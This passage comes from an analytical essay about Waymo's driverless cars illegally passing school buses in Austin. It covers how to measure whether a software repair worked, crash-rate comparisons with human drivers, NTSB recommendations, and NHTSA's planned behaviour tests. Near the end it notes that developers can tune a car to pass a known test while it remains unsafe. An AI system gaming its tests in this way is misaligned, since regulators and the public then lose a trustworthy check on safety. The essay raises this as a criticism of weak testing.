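|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 in 67 | 90% |
| 2,000 | 1 in 667 | 37% |
| 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 5% |
| 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | Practically zero |

So the company needs 6,000 encounters with buses without a failure before it can be reasonably sure that the repair has had any effect, and 60,000 to show that it has cut the failure rate to a tenth of what it was. A large fleet that met 5,000 buses a week would need 12 weeks to reach 60,000.

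The test in the Austin car park could not show that a rare fault had gone. If the two cars had made 200 passes in four hours, they would still have had a 90% chance of missing a fault that appears once in 2,000 encounters. Waymo may have had a more modest purpose. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* quotes a company statement describing its work with the district as collecting data on different light patterns and conditions, which is a good use for the seven buses.

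Suppose the repaired fleet meets another 40,000 buses and passes 5. The rate has fallen by 75%. If the repair had done nothing, chance would produce a result this favourable only about once in 500 times, so the repair clearly helped. It also left something unrepaired, and the engineers should examine the 5 remaining cases for a second cause, such as a wrong answer from a remote assistant. An investigator would learn more from finding such a cause than from the percentage.

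The formula assumes that encounters are independent, so it overstates how much they show about a repair. A car that meets the same bus at the same corner every morning is repeating nearly the same test. If the fault depends on low sun or an unusual arrangement of lights, thousands of encounters in other conditions provide little evidence about it. A company should therefore keep a separate count of encounters in situations that resemble the original failures.

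Simulation can supply more encounters, and the obvious first step is to replay the incidents that led to the repair. But a simulation that left out the remote assistant would have misrepresented what happened on East Oltorf Street.

A regulator could make this routine by requesting the number of encounters and failures before and after the repair with every software recall. Waymo would need to count every pass its cars detected, including those nobody cited. The mandatory crash reports don't include these figures.

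### A good average

Waymo's supporters can fairly object that this is a lot of attention for a rare mistake that hurt nobody. They can point out that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do.

There is now good independent evidence for this. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysed federal data on roughly 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove between 2021 and 2024, and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) explains that the institute left out minor bumps, which companies have to report and human drivers often don't. At these rates, Waymo had about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, a gap too large to be plausibly due to chance. Waymo's crashes were also generally less severe.

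The comparison has some weaknesses, though they are unlikely to reverse the overall result. The human figure includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it is a lower standard than the careful and competent driver of British law. Waymo's cars had a higher share of their crashes in the dark than human drivers did, which is odd because lidar doesn't need daylight. In Austin their crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, although Waymo was still testing there and had driven few miles.

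The result matters for policy. A reader who replied to Koopman's essay asked whether poor performance in a few rare situations might be acceptable in exchange for many fewer deaths. It probably would be if those were the only two options.

But an average crash rate can hide a serious fault. Suppose a fleet has 128 crashes in 100 million miles, where human drivers would have had 406. Then suppose the company leaves a known fault unrepaired, and in five more crashes its cars hit children getting off school buses. The fleet would still have 67% fewer crashes than human drivers, down from 68%. Nobody would notice the fault from that change in the average, but the children's parents would have good reason to ask why the company had not repaired it.

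The real fault was even less visible in the crash rate, because it caused no collisions. The institute's figures also end in 2024, and the software that caused the problem appeared in August 2025. Koopman argues that if the failures were new, the miles Waymo had driven before then were a poor guide to how its cars would behave around school buses, since different software had driven them. This is right about school buses but shouldn't be taken too far, because most of a driving system carries over from one release to the next, and a long record of few crashes is some evidence that a company tests its releases well. However, such a record can't show that the latest release is free of new faults.

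#### Compared with other drivers who pass school buses

Waymo also said in January that it was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Blad cites an estimate that drivers in the United States pass school buses illegally 42 million times a year. Koopman replied that Waymo's record on these violations was far worse than that of human drivers, perhaps ten times worse, although he called this a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

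Austin's figures give some support to Koopman. The district's cameras record a little over 7,000 violations a year by all drivers, or about 3,500 in half a school year. Waymo's cars committed 24 in roughly that time, or one in every 146. If they committed violations at the same rate as the average driver, they would also have made up one in every 146 encounters between a car and a stopped school bus. That seems like too large a share for one taxi fleet in a city of about a million people, even if its cars are on the road all day. Waymo could settle the question by publishing how often its cars encountered stopped school buses in Austin.

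#### What a suspension would have cost

Waymo's average crash rate is strongest as an argument against the school district's demand that it stop driving for several hours a day. During those hours, some of its passengers would travel with human drivers, who crash more often.

A suspension would have caused few extra crashes, however. Suppose Waymo drove 100,000 miles a week in Austin, a quarter of them during the hours on the district's list. If human drivers had covered those 25,000 miles instead, and the institute's national figures applied, there would have been one extra crash about every 14 weeks. Most crashes of this kind are minor, and the institute had found no advantage for Waymo in Austin. Meanwhile, Waymo's cars were illegally passing the district's buses about once a week, and each time they risked hitting a child. A temporary suspension in one city was therefore a reasonable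 request. Waymo could have offered a smaller step, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses, both of which Koopman suggests.

So the average safety record is a good reason to allow driverless taxis, but known faults in them should still be fixed. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, told CNN that robotaxis replace one set of transport problems with another. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises CNN's review of hundreds of reported incidents, which involved construction zones, floods and emergency crews as well as schoolchildren. Waymo answered, correctly, that these were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, but this is less reassuring because the same kinds of incident keep recurring.

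### Recommendations that nobody has to follow

A company can repair its own software. But many of the lessons of an investigation concern rules, staffing or other companies' cars, and the NTSB can only recommend changes to those.

In the past the Board has reported that recipients adopt more than 80% of its recommendations across all kinds of transport. That is impressive for advice, but an easy change to a manual counts as much as a new federal rule in that figure. Funk and Ramer report in *Fatal Virginia bus crash raises concerns about the long list* that commercial buses still lack the collision-avoidance and emergency braking systems now standard on many new cars.

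The record on automated driving looks worse. Koopman lists six recommendations, the oldest from 2015, for which the Board had rated the response from NHTSA or its parent department unacceptable. In one, the Board asked NHTSA to find a way to check that manufacturers limit driver assistance to the conditions they designed it for. The lack of that safeguard later mattered in the crash near Key Largo. Two others were the recommendations the Board made to NHTSA after Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe. The list dates from 2021, so some ratings may have changed. The Board also found a few other responses acceptable.

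NHTSA can have good reasons to refuse a recommendation. It has to consider costs that the Board can ignore, and a rule written too early may lock in a bad design. American law requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer the Board's recommendations within 90 days, so the public can usually find out the reasons. But the unacceptable ratings show that a government can explain its decision and still not act. The same limit would apply to a duty to answer the British inspectors.

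Koopman thinks even ignored recommendations are useful because they put on record what the industry should do. They also make it harder for a company to tell a jury that nobody could have foreseen a problem. Here liability supports investigation, since ignoring a recommendation can become expensive once somebody gets hurt, even if the recommendation has no legal force.

### A federal driving test

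The United States may soon turn some of these lessons into rules. In July 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, announced plans to regulate how automated vehicles behave on the road. The agency will first ask the public and the industry which "behavioral competencies" a car needs, then develop tests to measure them. Morrison wants to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA is also removing requirements written for human drivers, such as the requirement for a manual brake pedal.

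Koopman had called for something similar in January, with federal tests for school buses, stop signs, red lights, pedestrian crossings and railway crossings. The tests would keep clearly incapable cars off the road and give NHTSA firmer grounds for a recall if a car that had passed a test later broke the same rule in traffic. For repairs, the main benefit would be that every company would have to rerun the tests after each software change, so all of them could end up testing for a fault that one had discovered.

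Morrison wants manufacturers to be able to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. That is a sensible aim for a legal standard, but a car can comply and still be unsafe. A car that passes a test 50 times in a row could still have a failure rate of 1 in 17, and developers who know the test in advance can tune a car to pass it. Waymo's cars usually stopped for school buses even with the fault, so they might well have passed such a test.

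NHTSA could reduce this problem by varying the tests without warning and by requiring companies to report their failures per encounter on real roads. Koopman would have states give automated systems penalty points, as they do human drivers, so that repeated violations would force a company to stop driving in the places where the violations occurred. Under that scheme, Austin would not have needed Waymo's agreement to get the company's cars off the road at school times.

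Tests of how the car behaves around school buses should also cover both its software and the remote assistants who advise it. On East Oltorf Street, the car stopped correctly and then acted on bad advice from an assistant.
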